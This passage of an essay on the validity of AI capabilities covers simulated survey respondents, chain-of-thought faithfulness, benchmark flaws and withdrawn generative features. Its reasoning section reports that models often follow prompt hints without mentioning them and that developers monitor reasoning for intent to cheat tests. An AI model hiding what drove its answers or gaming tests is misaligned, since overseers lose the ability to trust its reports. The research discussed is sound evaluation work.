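*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that researchers usually compare answers one question at a time, which can't reveal this problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which simulated samples similarly matched human averages but not the effects of one variable on another. Research cited in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that simulated answers also vary less than real ones and cluster around the opinions of younger, more liberal people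 in rich Western countries.

Of the three abilities, simulating survey respondents has the weakest case for withdrawal, because anyone who doubts a simulated result can pay for a real survey. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) proposes that companies use human data on the specific question to decide whether to trust, correct or abandon a simulation. A company can sometimes correct a simulation if it knows the size of the error. In a laptop study the paper cites, a model's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory were 64 to 90 per cent of the human figures, and a company could adjust for that. It could not do so for a new kind of product, because nobody has measured the error yet. A developer could reasonably support using simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire or rank familiar products, but forbid customers to present the results as evidence of what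 the public thinks.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users tend to read these steps as an explanation of the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, notes growing interest in using the steps to monitor models. For example, a developer might search a coding agent's reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat on a test. Such monitoring works only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

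*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a model's written reasoning to count as faithful. The reasoning must determine the answer (sufficiency), include everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and lead to a different answer if someone alters it (necessity). Developers can test these conditions by changing the text and running the model again. Emotion researchers can't run an equivalent test, because they can't repeat an event with a person's emotion removed.

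One study provides the best recent evidence for both sides. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models and recorded whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, a step was necessary less than 18 per cent of the time on tests of sentiment and mathematics. In o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a step was necessary 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

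A low figure doesn't prove that a model ignored its written steps, because it may have used two steps that contain the same information, and its answer will then survive the loss of either one. Even when the figure is high, the written reasoning may be incomplete. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, the model might write five steps that lead to B, depend on every one of them, and never mention the professor. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Such omissions matter most to a developer who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced a model.

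Models trained to reason seem better in this respect. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison used only one type of hint, a prompt that invites the model to agree with the user.

This ability is better suited to repair than to withdrawal, because a developer can say in advance what a successful test would look like. *Position* describes a test in which researchers use a model's reasoning to identify the decisive facts, change them, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Developers could also train models to pass this test, though a model might still leave out influences that the test never varied. Meanwhile, they can keep showing the text but describe it more modestly, such as "steps the model wrote" instead of "how the model decided".

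### What greater capability can fix

Some of these problems will shrink as models improve. Let *x* be the input, such as a transcript, *z* the hidden quality and *f*(*x*) the model's estimate of it. The average squared error then has two parts:

E[(*z* − *f*(*x*))²] = E[Var(*z* | *x*)] + E[(E[*z* | *x*] − *f*(*x*))²]

The last term is the distance between the model's estimate and the best estimate anyone could make from the same input. Better models reduce this term, which accounts for nearly all the error in tasks such as transcribing clear speech. The term before it, which no model can reduce, is the variation that remains among people whose inputs look the same, such as angry and calm people who are both scowling.

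The equation does not account for poor labels. If a developer trains a model on raters' impressions of *z*, greater capability can make its estimates of the trait only as accurate as the raters' own.

Greater capability could make written reasoning less informative. Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and may be less faithful in larger models. A more capable model may be able to solve more problems without writing anything down, which would explain both findings. Its written steps would then explain its answers to hard problems better than its answers to easy ones.

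The best argument against withdrawing these abilities is that the input can improve too. If the model also receives additional information *w*, the part of the error that no model could remove can only stay the same or fall:

E[Var(*z* | *x*, *w*)] ≤ E[Var(*z* | *x*)]

A face classifier receives only an image of a face, but a general-purpose model can read months of messages, a medical history or a long interview. The results from diaries and the effect of adding a country label support this argument. In the most impressive example, Park and colleagues gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews and had them predict each person's answers to a large American survey. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports that the models' accuracy was 85 per cent of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the models matched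 68 per cent.

However, more text of the same kind soon stops helping. When Zhu and colleagues increased the input from 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the best correlation rose from less than 0.06 for most traits to 0.22. The full transcript did no better than 1,000 tokens. Several days of diaries may be more useful than one long conversation because they show a person in different situations.

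Collecting richer context also takes more time and intrudes further on privacy. An employer with two hours to interview an applicant could give them a proper personality questionnaire instead, and a company that collects months of someone's messages creates a much larger privacy problem than a bad personality score. Richer context also doesn't provide a better standard to test models against. The diary studies mostly compared models' judgments with people's self-reports, so they can show that a model judges personality about as well as a friend does, but not who is right when the model and the person disagree.

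### Generative features that companies pulled

Companies have withdrawn several generative features soon after release, but none of the best-known were withdrawn for scientific invalidity. The table shows whether a more accurate model would remove the objection, the question that separated invalidity from other grounds for withdrawal in earlier cases.

| Feature | Time in service | Objection | Would accuracy remove it? |
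|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration of Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Three days | False scientific claims and invented references | Yes |
| Summaries of news notifications (Apple, suspended January 2025) | About three months | False headlines that seemed to come from news organisations | Yes |
| Instagram photographs as source material for AI images (Meta, July 2026) | Less than a week | Use of people's pictures without asking them first | No |
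| Image generation in Google Earth (Google, July 2026) | One day | Fake satellite pictures and images that broke Google's policies | No, since more convincing fakes would deceive more people |

Galactica comes closest to a case of invalidity. Meta trained it on scientific papers and presented it as a model that could reason about scientific knowledge. Critics replied that it only imitated the way scientists write, which is an objection to what its output was supposed to represent. But the failures that embarrassed Meta were false statements and citations of nonexistent papers, which readers could check, and fewer of these errors would have answered most of the complaints.

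Apple's summaries were unreliable, but nobody doubted that summarizing a headline is a meaningful task. One included a false claim that the BBC had reported the suicide of a murder suspect, who was alive. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news applications while it worked on them. It later brought them back with a warning.

The withdrawals of summer 2026 had even less to do with science. Meta's new image generator could draw on the photographs in any public Instagram account unless the owner opted out. Users raised privacy concerns, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA warned its members to change their settings (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). Meta said the feature had "missed the mark". When Google withdrew image generation from Google Earth, it cited people's trust in Google Earth as a reliable view of the world and screenshots that appeared to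 violate its policies (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*). The online researcher Henk van Ess had used the feature to add a nuclear reactor to a satellite image (Combs, 2026, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*), and the model had drawn what he wanted. Google plans to restore the feature with stricter safeguards, which would not resolve a scientific objection.

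These features disappeared quickly because their faults were easy to see, so the speed of a withdrawal is a poor guide to how badly a feature works. Readers can compare a false headline with the article below it, and anyone with a genuine satellite picture can expose a fake reactor. An employer has nothing similar to check a personality score against, so a false score may stay in use for years.

### What a benchmark score proves

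In 2026 OpenAI judged SWE-bench Verified invalid, but this is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), not a capability. It contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores. The company examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that was not given in the problem. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also recall some of the problems or their solutions from training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark instead of skill at programming, which Messick would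 have called construct-irrelevant variance.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent were sound, at least 10 per cent of the benchmark must have consisted of faulty tasks that the model still passed, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete solutions.

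Engineers found these faults by comparing the tests with the problems. Benchmarks for less definite abilities are harder to correct. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition; the other definitions were contested. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse.

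Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, such as reasoning, did. When Desai and colleagues divided scoring formats only into AI-judged and all others, a shared concept no longer made rankings more similar.

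In one widely reported test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other tests of bias. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning and misleadingly report a reduction in bias.

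Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores on unrelated tests rise together, which complicates these comparisons. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods for extracting separate abilities from benchmark results often just measured model size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately identified abilities that were easier to interpret, and it predicted results on new benchmarks better. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that developers also need a theory of how an ability relates to others, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for psychological tests.

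Good benchmarks are possible. In a study by Desai and colleagues, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests clearly measured something different from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This supports reporting the two refusal rates separately, as OpenAI did for identifying speakers but not for ungrounded inferences.

A developer that wants to show its model can judge character therefore needs more than a high score on a test labeled as measuring that ability. It would have to show that the score agrees with other measures of the ability, holds up under a different scoring format, and reflects more than the model's size. A low score is not conclusive either, because the test may be broken. But under a rule like Microsoft's, which counts missing evidence against a use, a developer with only a doubtful benchmark would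 still have to find better evidence or stop supporting the use.
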